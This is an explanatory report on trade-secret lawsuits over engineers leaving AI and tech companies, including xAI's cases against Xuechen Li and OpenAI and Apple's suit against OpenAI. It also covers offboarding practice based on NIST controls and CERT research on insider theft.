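An older dispute involved Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became the company Waymo. According to Waymo, he downloaded about 14,000 confidential files in December 2015. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber bought in August 2016.

Waymo got some of its best early evidence by accident, when a supplier copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. The board closely resembled Waymo's own design for lidar, the laser sensors that let a car measure its surroundings. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. That May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski off lidar work. Alsup found that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had the files when it hired him, but allowed Uber's self-driving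 programme to continue. Levandowski invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber dismissed him for failing to cooperate.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive said he didn't believe any Waymo secrets had reached Uber's technology, but the jury never decided whether he was right.

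Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count, for stealing an internal document that tracked the project's progress, and Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. The criminal case didn't show that Uber built anything with the stolen trade secret.

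### Linwei Ding's start-up

Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. Over the following year, while Google was still paying him, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work.

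Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He resigned within weeks. Google then learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company searched its older logs and found uploads going back more than a year and a half.

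In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury evidently disagreed, which suggests that information can remain a trade secret even when many employees have access to it. Prosecutors had to prove what Ding took and what he intended, but not that either start-up used the material.

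Ding's case closely resembles the only real example in RAND's entry on former employees. But he did the copying while he was still employed and had valid access, so even a planner who considered only people with authorised access would have had to prepare for him.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped train its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) claims his work gave him access to components across all the company's technology. In June and July 2025 xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares. On 25 July, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

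On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for all company documents and returned them. xAI alleges that this was a lie, and that it relied on the certificate when it let him leave without further investigation. The company discovered the copying on 11 August, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI, during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. The logs had apparently held the evidence for 17 days by then, including his entire notice period.

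The company wrote to Li that day and met him twice later in the week, with his criminal defence lawyer present. According to the complaint, he admitted, in person and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let experts copy and search his devices and accounts. xAI says he had changed the password to the most important account a week earlier and claimed not to remember the new one. The company sued him on 28 August.

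A handwritten admission would be powerful evidence that he took files, though the description comes from the company suing him. It would be weaker evidence of what the files were worth. In its complaint, the company claims they could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, but it identifies them only as advanced AI technologies with better features than ChatGPT's.

On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term measure a court can impose before it hears the full case. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three working days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to return any of that information he held on paper, provide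 his passwords, and list everywhere he had stored it. He was not allowed to delete or alter anything himself. The order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, and he could buy new ones.

Lin also barred Li from any role involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers. For someone who trains language models, this was close to a ban on working in his field. The restrictions would last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted, which gave xAI considerable control over how long they lasted.

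California's hostility to noncompetes didn't prevent the ban on AI work, at least for a few weeks. Lin had evidence that Li had copied files, so she didn't have to assume that he would misuse whatever he remembered. His lawyer also conceded that some form of order would follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Lin let Li identify the parts he would refuse to obey on that ground, but thought the ban didn't raise that problem.

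The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court or the parties extended it. Lin decided only that the evidence justified temporary measures and made no final finding that Li had misappropriated a trade secret. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, and Li never worked there.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired eight xAI engineers and executives as part of a scheme to obtain trade secrets. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly taken source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. Several had dealt with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave and said it was lawfully looking for talented people.

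OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. On 24 February 2026 Lin ruled that they didn't, because the complaint described what the employees had done but almost nothing that OpenAI had done. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal. She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

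Lin considered several ways an employer can be liable for a recruit's theft. An employer can be liable if it acquired or used the secrets itself, but xAI didn't allege that OpenAI had received any of the files or put them into its systems. It can also be liable if it induced the theft, but xAI didn't allege that anyone had told Li or Fraiture to bring files, or had made their jobs depend on it. It was not enough that they had copied material while negotiating with a recruiter. Finally, an employer can sometimes be liable for what its employees do in their jobs, but Li never became an OpenAI employee, so he couldn't have used the files there.

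This last point was awkward for xAI. The restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, which reduced the chance that his files would reach a competitor but also removed xAI's best argument that OpenAI had benefited from them. Most employers would probably still choose to protect the secret, since suing for damages is a poor substitute. But an employer that acts quickly against a departing employee can expect a weaker case against the company that hired them.

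Lin gave xAI until 17 March to correct its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused the company's request for a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have investigated adequately before suing. The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly revealed how xAI used reinforcement learning and other methods to improve Grok 4 after its main training. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that xAI argued OpenAI was behind in these methods and wanted to learn them from him.

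Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not allow another. She held that asking recruits about past projects and working out where they would fit best were routine parts of hiring. If such questions counted as inducing theft, she reasoned, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

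Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* sets out the two parts of her reasoning on Li's presentation. The first concerned what OpenAI knew. The complaint relied on a slide marked "confidential" that Li had allegedly shown or read aloud. But the engineers listening might have thought the word referred to the recruitment process, which OpenAI had asked him to keep private. Even if they understood that it referred to xAI, they might have thought the material was sensitive but not a trade secret. Because these innocent explanations were just as plausible, xAI needed facts that weighed against them, and it offered none.

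The second part concerned what OpenAI did. Even if Li had disclosed a secret, xAI alleged only that OpenAI's staff had listened. Lin held that a company must do something active to acquire a secret, so hearing one that a candidate volunteers isn't enough. The candidate may be liable for revealing it, and the company may become liable if it later uses the secret knowing where it came from.

This rule makes hiring much safer for employers. If Hanna blurts out an old employer's method in an interview, her interviewers haven't broken the law just by hearing it. But they may later choose a similar method without being able to say whether her remark influenced them, and her old employer would find it very hard to prove that it did.

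Critics of the ruling could object, with some force, that xAI had no way to see what OpenAI's engineers did after the presentation without discovery, because AI companies keep their training methods secret. But if a few resignations and a presentation were enough to start discovery, any developer that lost staff could demand to see a competitor's research. Employers might then avoid hiring from litigious companies, and researchers at those companies would have fewer places to go.

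On 13 July 2026 xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, arguing that xAI had sued first and looked for evidence afterwards. The appeal had reached the Ninth Circuit by late July, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. If that court disagrees with Lin about passive listening, AI developers will have to be much more careful about what candidates tell them.

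### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 in a dispute over information about product designs, components, manufacturing, testing and suppliers, not AI models. OpenAI is developing its first consumer devices and has hired more than 400 people from Apple, many times the number in xAI's complaint. Apple also sued io Products, which is working with OpenAI on a device, as well as Tang Yew Tan, who left Apple and became OpenAI's head of hardware, and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer.

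Apple's complaint is much more specific than xAI's about how information left the company. It alleges that Liu failed to return a company laptop, that a fault in Apple's systems let him reach shared folders after he left, and that he downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple also alleges that OpenAI actively sought its information. It says that people who had already moved to OpenAI advised candidates on what to take and how to avoid security checks, and that OpenAI encouraged Apple employees in interviews to share drawings, components and other materials from unreleased products.

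Apple brought its trade secret claims only under federal law. That spares it a dispute over California's rule on identifying secrets before discovery.

OpenAI denies the allegations and says that Apple is treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), a summary of reports by larger news organisations, OpenAI said that Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find material for their own work. It blamed Apple's account management for leaving former staff with access, and said that Tan had told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. A request from a former colleague would make Liu's actions look less sinister, but it wouldn't necessarily give him permission to keep the files.

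In August, Apple asked for an injunction and for early access to OpenAI's documents. Judge Edward Davila ruled on the documents on 13 October. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to hand over interview guides, scripts and technical presentations connected with former Apple employees who had applied to its hardware and robotics teams. It had five days to produce material it had already collected and 14 days for the rest. Davila also let Apple read messages that Liu and another former Apple employee had exchanged since January 2026, and question both of them and Tan under oath.

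These documents could answer the question on which xAI's case failed. Interview instructions to ask candidates about a difficult project would support OpenAI's account, while instructions to have them bring an unreleased component would support Apple's. Lin decided xAI's case without any such documents because it never reached discovery.

Davila refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, batteries and power management, or to broader records of what the recruits had made since joining. Apple can still make a narrower request. The refusal protects OpenAI's secrets from a competitor, but for now it keeps Apple from checking whether Apple's information has influenced a product.

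According to Infobae, Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing Apple's trade secrets in March 2026. OpenAI's expert disputed that the evidence showed any relevant use of the file. Apple's expert also reported that in June Liu had asked a colleague to restore certain company devices and use them more often. Restoring a device can overwrite older data, even if that isn't the reason for doing it. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that Davila called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

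At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed trade secrets while the case continues, a promise Davila can enforce (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). OpenAI must also make forensic images (exact copies of everything on a device) for 14 employees whose devices may hold Apple's information.

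Apple originally wanted to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets, which Davila called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only a few bad apples, not 400, and knew who they were. Even by Apple's account, then, most of its former employees at OpenAI had done nothing that called for a search. The 14 people make up less than 4% of that group.

As of that hearing, no court had decided whether OpenAI's hardware contains Apple's secrets. OpenAI's promise isn't an admission and doesn't stop the company from developing its devices, and Davila's remark wasn't a finding of theft.

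Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused Apple of benefiting from a similar theft. It alleged that an unnamed person had joined from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months, and returned to Apple after sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly included pictures of unreleased hardware, manufacturing data and supplier details. Freedom Bunker reports that some of the transfers were made just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, the person's last day.

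OpenAI says that this person then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it has policies against using other companies' information and had found no evidence of this. OpenAI asked Davila for time to investigate and possibly bring its own claims. If OpenAI's account is right, an experienced former employee whom Apple had reason to welcome back also brought a competitor's files.

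### Proving that a company used a secret

Apple may eventually be able to take apart an OpenAI device and compare its finish or parts with Apple's designs. An AI developer has much less to examine, because a competitor's training code stays on private servers and the finished model doesn't show which ideas went into it.

Courts sometimes accept indirect evidence of copying. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in such disputes, describes a case in which two programs had the same odd bugs, which were unlikely to appear in both unless someone had copied the code. In another case, a company with no experience in an industry suddenly released a competing product. Patent applications can also show that a competitor has begun working on something new to it.

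The closest precedent for AI is *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), another self-driving case in California. WeRide's former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology had allegedly copied source code and founded a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The judge found the evidence strong enough to grant a preliminary injunction, which protected WeRide temporarily but did not decide the case.

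A similar argument would be harder to make about a language model. Leading developers release improved models every few months, and a new start-up can build on models that others have published. If a model suddenly gets better at mathematics, the cause might be a stolen training method, a published paper or more computing power. Small teams also produce good models faster than outsiders expect, so an expert would struggle to say that a result was impossible without theft.

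It is still easier to prove that a company used copied code than that it used a remembered idea. If Hanna's new employer used her old team's file, its code might contain the same variable names, comments or mistakes, and a court that got access to the code could find them. If she explained the method and a colleague wrote new code, the two programs would share only an idea that another researcher might have had independently.

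### What a court can get back

The restraining order against Li shows how much a court can do when it moves quickly. Judge Lin could make him surrender his devices, bar him from deleting evidence, and require him to say where every copy was. The order came 39 days after the alleged copying, which is fast for a lawsuit but left plenty of time to send a file to someone else.

The order against Li could fully work only if all the copies were found. According to xAI, Li had several undisclosed accounts, which the company learned of only by examining his devices. A court can punish someone for lying about where the files are, but it can't search an account that nobody has identified. If a stranger in another country already has a copy, the order does little to recover it.

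Lin also prohibited Li from using or disclosing confidential information, which under Li's contract included unwritten knowledge and know-how. This covered what he remembered, but nobody could inspect his memory for compliance. The ban on generative AI work would end once the files were gone, even though he would still remember what he knew about training Grok. After that, xAI would have to rely on him to comply and on its chances of noticing if he didn't.

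OpenAI's undertaking to Apple has a similar weakness. An investigator can search 14 employees' devices for Apple's files. But an engineer who spent years choosing metal finishes at Apple knows which suppliers were reliable and which processes failed, and will probably use some of that experience in every decision. Part of it may be a trade secret and part is surely general skill, and neither searching a laptop nor getting a promise from OpenAI separates the two.

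Delay matters more for AI methods than for most hardware. Apple sued in July and obtained its promise from OpenAI 96 days later, with the main questions still undecided. A training method that was useful for only two months would have lost all its value by then. A court order might still protect a method that stays useful for several years, or stop a competitor from running stolen code, but it wouldn't undo the lead the competitor had already gained.

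### Which disputes reach court

We can't tell from these cases how often departing employees take secrets. Of the roughly 2,000 technical staff who may leave ten large AI companies each year, only a handful appear in lawsuits. Most of the others probably took no files, but some may have done so without anyone noticing.

Detection has largely depended on records and luck. Logs exposed Ding and Li, and a misdirected email helped to expose Levandowski. A company with poor logs will find fewer thefts and bring fewer cases, so an absence of lawsuits may only reflect poor detection. Lack of evidence also rules out nearly all cases about remembered information, because California courts require evidence of misuse and a former employee who simply remembers something leaves almost none.

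Many employers also settle these matters privately. xAI says it first sent Li a letter, met him twice and held off suing when he agreed to a search. If he had supplied the right password and the search had satisfied the company, the dispute might never have become public. Employers may prefer to settle privately because a lawsuit draws attention to their security failures and can force them to describe their secrets to a competitor.

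The companies that sue tend to be rich, and some have other reasons to sue. Musk had already sued OpenAI over its change from a non-profit, and OpenAI called xAI's trade secret case part of a "campaign of harassment". Apple is OpenAI's partner but may soon compete with it in another business. A small developer that lost a better idea to a larger company might be unable to afford years of litigation or fear having to pay the other side's costs as well.

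Some accusations become public only because of another dispute. OpenAI accuses a former employee, who left on 2 June 2026, of taking its files to Apple. It raised the matter in court more than four months later, after Apple had sued and on the morning a judge was due to consider an injunction against OpenAI.

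## What does good offboarding consist of?

Good offboarding closes every account a leaver could use, recovers the company's property, and reviews recent activity while there is still time to act on it. xAI's monitoring software had apparently logged Xuechen Li's alleged copying of files before he resigned, but the company didn't notice until ten days after his last day. Offboarding works best against copied files and forgotten accounts. It can do little about what people remember beyond explaining their duties.

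### Standards and checklists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies follow and many companies borrow from. Its control PS-4 covers departing staff. According to myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, which reproduces the text, the organisation must disable the person's access within a set time, cancel their credentials, hold an exit interview that covers security, and recover security-related property. It must also keep access to any information and systems the person controlled.

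NIST lets each organisation set its own time limit for disabling a departing employee's access, as the text in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security* shows. Cloud services that handle sensitive US defence data have one hour. A Texas university has 72 hours after the employee's last day, according to TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. Under a 72-hour limit, a researcher who left an AI developer on a Friday could start at a rival on Monday morning with her old account still open.

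A companion control, PS-5, covers people who change jobs within the organisation. The employer has to confirm that they still need their existing access and adjust it if they don't. If this isn't done, a researcher who has worked on four teams may still have the permissions from all four when she resigns, and someone then has to find them all.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite both controls in the only protective measure in their framework that is specifically about departing staff. The measure belongs to the second of their five security levels, and each higher level includes everything below it. It covers both employees and contractors, and consists of promptly removing access, recovering devices and storage media, confirming that no company data remains in personal accounts, and reminding people of their continuing duties.

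The most practical checklist comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) assigns each task to a department, with a deadline and a space for the initials of whoever completes it. Human resources should have the finished form before the person leaves. The table below gives CERT's owner for each step, or a suggested owner where CERT names none.

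| Step | Main owner | Leavers it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of accounts, equipment and agreements | Human resources and IT | People who take files or still have access |
| Deciding what access continues during notice | Manager and security staff | People who might take files |
| Reviewing recent activity | Security staff and the owners of the data | People who take files |
| Handing over work | Manager | Anyone who runs a system or knows something colleagues need |
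| Exit interview | Human resources or a more senior manager | People who rely on memory, and people with safety concerns |
| Recovering devices and documents | IT, records and physical security staff | People who take files or forget they have them |
| Removing accounts, tokens and shared credentials | IT security | People who still have access |
| Checking that removal worked | A second person in security | People who still have access |
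| Following up after the last day | Human resources, security and legal staff | Everyone |

### Before anyone resigns

An employer can close only the accounts it knows about. Gardner and colleagues recommend keeping a list of every account assigned to each person and all the equipment they hold. At an AI developer, the list should also include access to code repositories, experiment records and computing clusters, along with any software keys the person created. If nobody has kept this list, IT staff have to reconstruct it in the few days between a resignation and the person's last day.

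Some tools make removing a departing employee's access much easier. At the third RAND security level, a change to the list of people allowed into a protected project takes effect automatically in every connected system. Administrators get special privileges only for a particular task, and these expire automatically. An employer that uses both has fewer permissions to find when someone resigns and is less likely to overlook one.

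Employers also need logs that go back far enough. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012), a paper by CERT researchers, recommends keeping at least 30 days of activity logs, so that the employer can review them if someone leaves without notice. The employer must stop the person under review from altering the logs, and must be able to trust whoever reads them. Thirty days is a low minimum, because Google needed much older logs to trace Linwei Ding's uploads.

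The same researchers advise employers to have new hires agree that the company owns its confidential information and may monitor how they use it. Getting this agreement after someone resigns would be much harder, because they would have little reason to sign.

*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk of the law firm Fenwick, recommends monitoring valuable employees more closely even before they give notice, if they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. Li's case fits this advice, since he had just sold shares with xAI's help. But share sales are a poor warning sign at a company that lets hundreds of employees sell at once. Trying to find out who is interviewing elsewhere also means watching people who are only considering their options, most of whom may stay.

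### Whether to keep someone working through notice

When Hanna, the invented researcher, gives notice, her employer can leave her access unchanged, reduce it to what she needs for the handover, put her on garden leave, or end her employment that day.

Cutting off all of a departing employee's access immediately protects anything the company produces from then on. It doesn't recover files she copied last week, and the company may lose the chance to have her explain how a system works. If her colleagues see that everyone who gives notice is out of the building within an hour, those who plan to resign will finish preparing to leave before they say anything, and some will give no notice at all.

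A reasonable compromise is to decide access project by project. Hanna might keep access to the code she is handing over and lose access to unreleased models, other teams' results and planning meetings. Someone who can approve code changes or grant permissions should lose those powers on the first day of notice, because a colleague can take them over quickly. Garden leave makes more sense for the few people who would keep learning new secrets through their ordinary work.

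Dismissals need a different order of events. The employer knows the date in advance, and the person may be angry. NIST's commentary on PS-4, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling people they have lost their jobs. The US government has separate guidance for these cases, the Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024).

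### Reviewing recent activity

Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity on each side of the departure, and 90 days if the records exist. The reviewer looks for company information going to personal email, a competitor or private cloud storage. Any activity after the last day is suspicious in itself, because the account should no longer work.

In the process the 2012 CERT report recommends, human resources tells IT when someone with access to valuable information is leaving. IT staff or their software then check how that person has recently used the information, looking for things like unusually large downloads or emails to outside addresses with large attachments. If something looks wrong, they tell the data owner, the person who decides who may use the information. The data owner and human resources agree on a response, and the employer can raise the matter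 at the exit interview.

The data owner's part is easy to skip and probably matters most at an AI developer. A security analyst can see that Hanna downloaded 40 files of training results, but only someone who knows her work can tell whether she needed them for the handover.

The CERT researchers illustrate the problem with an invented software developer, Steve, who downloads his employer's source code in stages over six months before joining a friend's start-up. Colleagues notice, but they think he is a workaholic and don't report it. When he resigns, his manager asks him to train a junior colleague and nobody checks the logs. The company finds the downloads only after customers start cancelling orders.

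### CERT's research on theft around resignation

The recommendation to look at an employee's last month rests on a small set of cases. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) presents CERT's analysis of 48 thefts prosecuted in American courts. Well over half of the thieves took at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving. A larger CERT set of 86 cases also included many thefts in the last 30 days (Software Engineering Institute, 2011).

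*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) later examined how long the review period should be. It estimated that reviewing the last two months of employment could catch about 70% of thieves. That figure is the share who took something during those two months, so it assumes that the reviewer recognises the theft in the logs. The researchers left the task of telling theft from ordinary work to later research, and they knew of no organisation that had tried the method.

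CERT found two overlapping patterns in its theft cases, whereas nearly all its sabotage cases followed a single pattern, according to a book chapter published by InformIT. In 27 of the 48 theft cases, the thief was what CERT calls an Entitled Independent, who acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The other 21 involved an Ambitious Leader, who recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose.

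Entitled Independents often felt that the information was theirs. About three-quarters took material from their own area of work, and 37% had helped to develop it. A third had expressed dissatisfaction, usually after the employer refused a request for something like a raise or a promotion. Another 37% took the information in case they ever needed it. A researcher who invented a training method and wants a record of her own work could easily think this way, and Ding gave Google much the same explanation.

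People like this may respond to a clear question about what they have and a simple way to return it. In CERT's study, 41% of the Entitled Independents had signed an agreement and stole anyway. That figure can't show whether agreements deter theft, because CERT didn't study people who signed and took nothing.

The Ambitious Leader pattern matters more when a group leaves to found a company. Each person's downloads may look ordinary even if the group's downloads together cover a whole system. If five members of a training team resign within a month, the reviewer should check each person's activity separately and also compare activity across the group.

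These numbers may not apply directly to AI developers. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues warned that nobody could generalise from the cases with confidence. All the thieves had been caught and prosecuted, and people who copy files shortly before resigning may be easier to catch than others. The cases are also at least 15 years old and come from many industries, and the stolen goods included customer databases and commercial software. An AI researcher may need only a page of settings, which is far less conspicuous than a database. The sample also covers only thefts from computer systems, so it leaves out everyone who used only what they remembered.

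CERT found that most thieves in its sample stole something shortly before they left, but that doesn't mean most departing employees steal.

The cases of Anthony Levandowski, Ding and Li all fit the two-month period. But they became public because somebody found evidence, so they may share the bias in CERT's sample.

### True and false alarms

Suppose 300 employees leave an AI developer each year, and 2% of them take files. The developer's review software flags 80% of those who take files and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. All four numbers are invented, since no developer has published real ones.

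Six of the 300 people take files, and the software flags about five of them. It also flags about 15 of the 294 people who take nothing.

| | Took files | Took nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | About 5 | About 15 |
| Not flagged | About 1 | About 279 |

Only a quarter of the 20 alarms are therefore genuine, even though the software is right about most people. If 0.5% of leavers took files instead of 2%, about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. An employer that treated each alarm as proof would accuse far more innocent people than thieves.

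A careful second look can greatly reduce the number of people the employer has to interview. Suppose a data owner who knows the work clears 90% of the innocent people and mistakenly clears 10% of the guilty ones. About four real cases and one or two false ones then remain. The employer interviews six people instead of 20, but now misses nearly two of the six thieves.

The same arithmetic is a reason to concentrate on leavers. If the company ran the software on 3,000 employees and three of them took files in a year, it would get about 150 false alarms and two real ones. Its security staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

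CERT's findings make the example less favourable. If the review covers only the last two months, and 70% of thieves take something in that time, the software could catch only about four of the six. If it detected 80% of those, it would flag three or four. A longer review period would cover more of the thefts, but also more ordinary work that might look suspicious.

### Handover and the exit interview

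During the handover, the employer makes sure that it can still use everything Hanna ran. PS-4 requires the employer to keep access to systems a leaver controlled. This matters because a research team may depend on a script that runs under one person's account. If IT closes the account before the script is moved, the script stops, and someone may reopen the account to get it working again. The manager should move each document, program and key to a new owner before Hanna's last day. Gardner and colleagues suggest keeping the leaver's recent email, such as the last hundred days.

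A good handover also leaves the company less dependent on Hanna's memory. She still knows just as much, but her successor is less likely to call her three months later with a technical question. Such a call could lead them to discuss both companies' work.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that human resources or a manager one level up conduct the exit interview, and that physical security staff hold a separate security debriefing. The employer should be specific in both meetings. Telling Hanna that everything she learned is confidential gives her no usable guidance and overstates the company's rights. The employer would help her more by explaining that an unpublished table of training settings belongs to the company, that her skill at debugging large runs belongs to her, and whom she can ask about cases in between.

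In an exit interview, the interviewer can ask the departing employee which personal devices and accounts she used for work, whether any old backups contain company files, and which company folders are still shared with her personal email address. People answer such questions more honestly if the interviewer treats forgotten files as a normal problem to sort out. She may also know about security weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

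Many employers end offboarding by asking the leaver to sign a document. An optional addition to PS-4 has leavers acknowledge in writing any legally binding duties that continue after they go. Counihan and colleagues recommend a sworn certificate that the person has returned everything. These documents can be valuable in court, but they are weak evidence that someone has complied, as xAI says it discovered with Li. An employer should therefore finish reviewing the logs before it asks for a signature. It should also limit the certificate to property and trade secrets, since exit agreements that restrict what people can say about safety raise separate problems.

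### The last day

On the last day, Hanna returns her laptop, phone, badge, keys and any device that generates login codes, and IT staff check them against the inventory. An employer that has already set up the necessary software may be able to lock or erase a missing device remotely. The second RAND security level requires such software on phones, laptops and tablets that can reach systems holding algorithmic insights.

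Files in personal accounts need more care. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept either return or deletion. Deletion is usually enough for an old backup that nobody disputes. But if the employer suspects Hanna took something deliberately, it should ask her to preserve the files until an independent expert has copied them. Deleting them would also destroy the evidence of what she had and whether she sent it elsewhere.

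IT staff then close her accounts. CERT's checklist includes remote access, email, cloud services, specialised applications, backup accounts and the company's social media. IT staff also remove her from the access lists for server rooms, and from mailing lists and automated alerts that could otherwise keep sending her information.

When an administrator leaves, the company must close her own accounts and also change every shared password she knew, along with the credentials for test accounts, network equipment and the accounts that programs use to communicate with each other. This is tedious and can break things, so teams tend to postpone it. There is much less to change at a company that gives people individual, temporary credentials instead of shared ones.

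Two of CERT's cases show how much damage a former employee can do through one account left open. One organisation dismissed its director of information technology but didn't close his administrative account. About a month later he used it to delete roughly 1,000 files from the company's web server. In the other case, a systems administrator at a messaging company had reported a security flaw that managers didn't fix. Six months after he resigned, his email account still worked, and he used it to tell 5,600 customers about the flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and the company went out of business soon afterwards.

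The administrator's case happened partly because the company did not listen when he warned it about the flaw while he worked there. An exit interviewer who asked about unresolved security concerns would have given managers another chance to fix it.

### Checks and follow-up

In both cases, checking the accounts the next morning could have revealed the problem. Someone other than the person who closed Hanna's accounts should compare the full list of them with what each system now shows, and confirm that her old credentials no longer work. Apple alleges that a fault in its own systems let a former engineer reach shared folders after he left, a kind of failure that only a test would reveal. Gardner and colleagues also recommend regular audits of the accounts on every system, which can find accounts that were never on any list.

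The employer should tell colleagues that Hanna has left, without saying why. Gardner and colleagues suggest a two-sentence message that gives the person's name and asks staff not to share confidential information with them. Otherwise a former teammate may add her to a document or let her into the building out of habit. Suppliers and research partners who dealt with her also need to know.

Security staff keep reviewing the closed accounts for at least 30 days. After that, the employer can do little beyond giving Hanna a contact for questions about what she may use and making it easy for her to return a file that turns up in an old backup a year later.

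One RAND measure could still work after an employee has left. At the fourth security level, a company plants slightly different versions of sensitive documents so that it can trace a leaked version to the person or group that had it. This probably wouldn't help if a former employee explains an idea in her own words. In research, a deliberately altered training setting could also mislead the company's own staff.

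### Privacy and trust

In the monitoring example, about 15 innocent people a year come under suspicion as they are leaving. Some will tell former colleagues about it. Others may want to return, as several researchers have done at OpenAI.

In a survey by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, people who run insider risk programmes were significantly concerned that restrictions and monitoring could undermine trust, reduce productivity, infringe employees' rights and drive away good staff. Gardner and colleagues, who report the survey, recommend that employers also use what they call positive incentives, such as fair treatment, recognition and help with personal difficulties. They consider these especially suitable for creative workplaces whose staff are in demand elsewhere, because heavy controls may push those people towards competitors. AI developers fit this description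 well, and could lose more knowledge through resignations caused by monitoring than they save by catching occasional theft.

CERT's evidence for positive incentives is limited. Its researchers used press reports and books to rate how engaged and supported the insiders in real incidents had seemed, and they acknowledge that this method was inexact. But positive incentives intrude little on privacy, and an employer has other reasons to treat its staff well.

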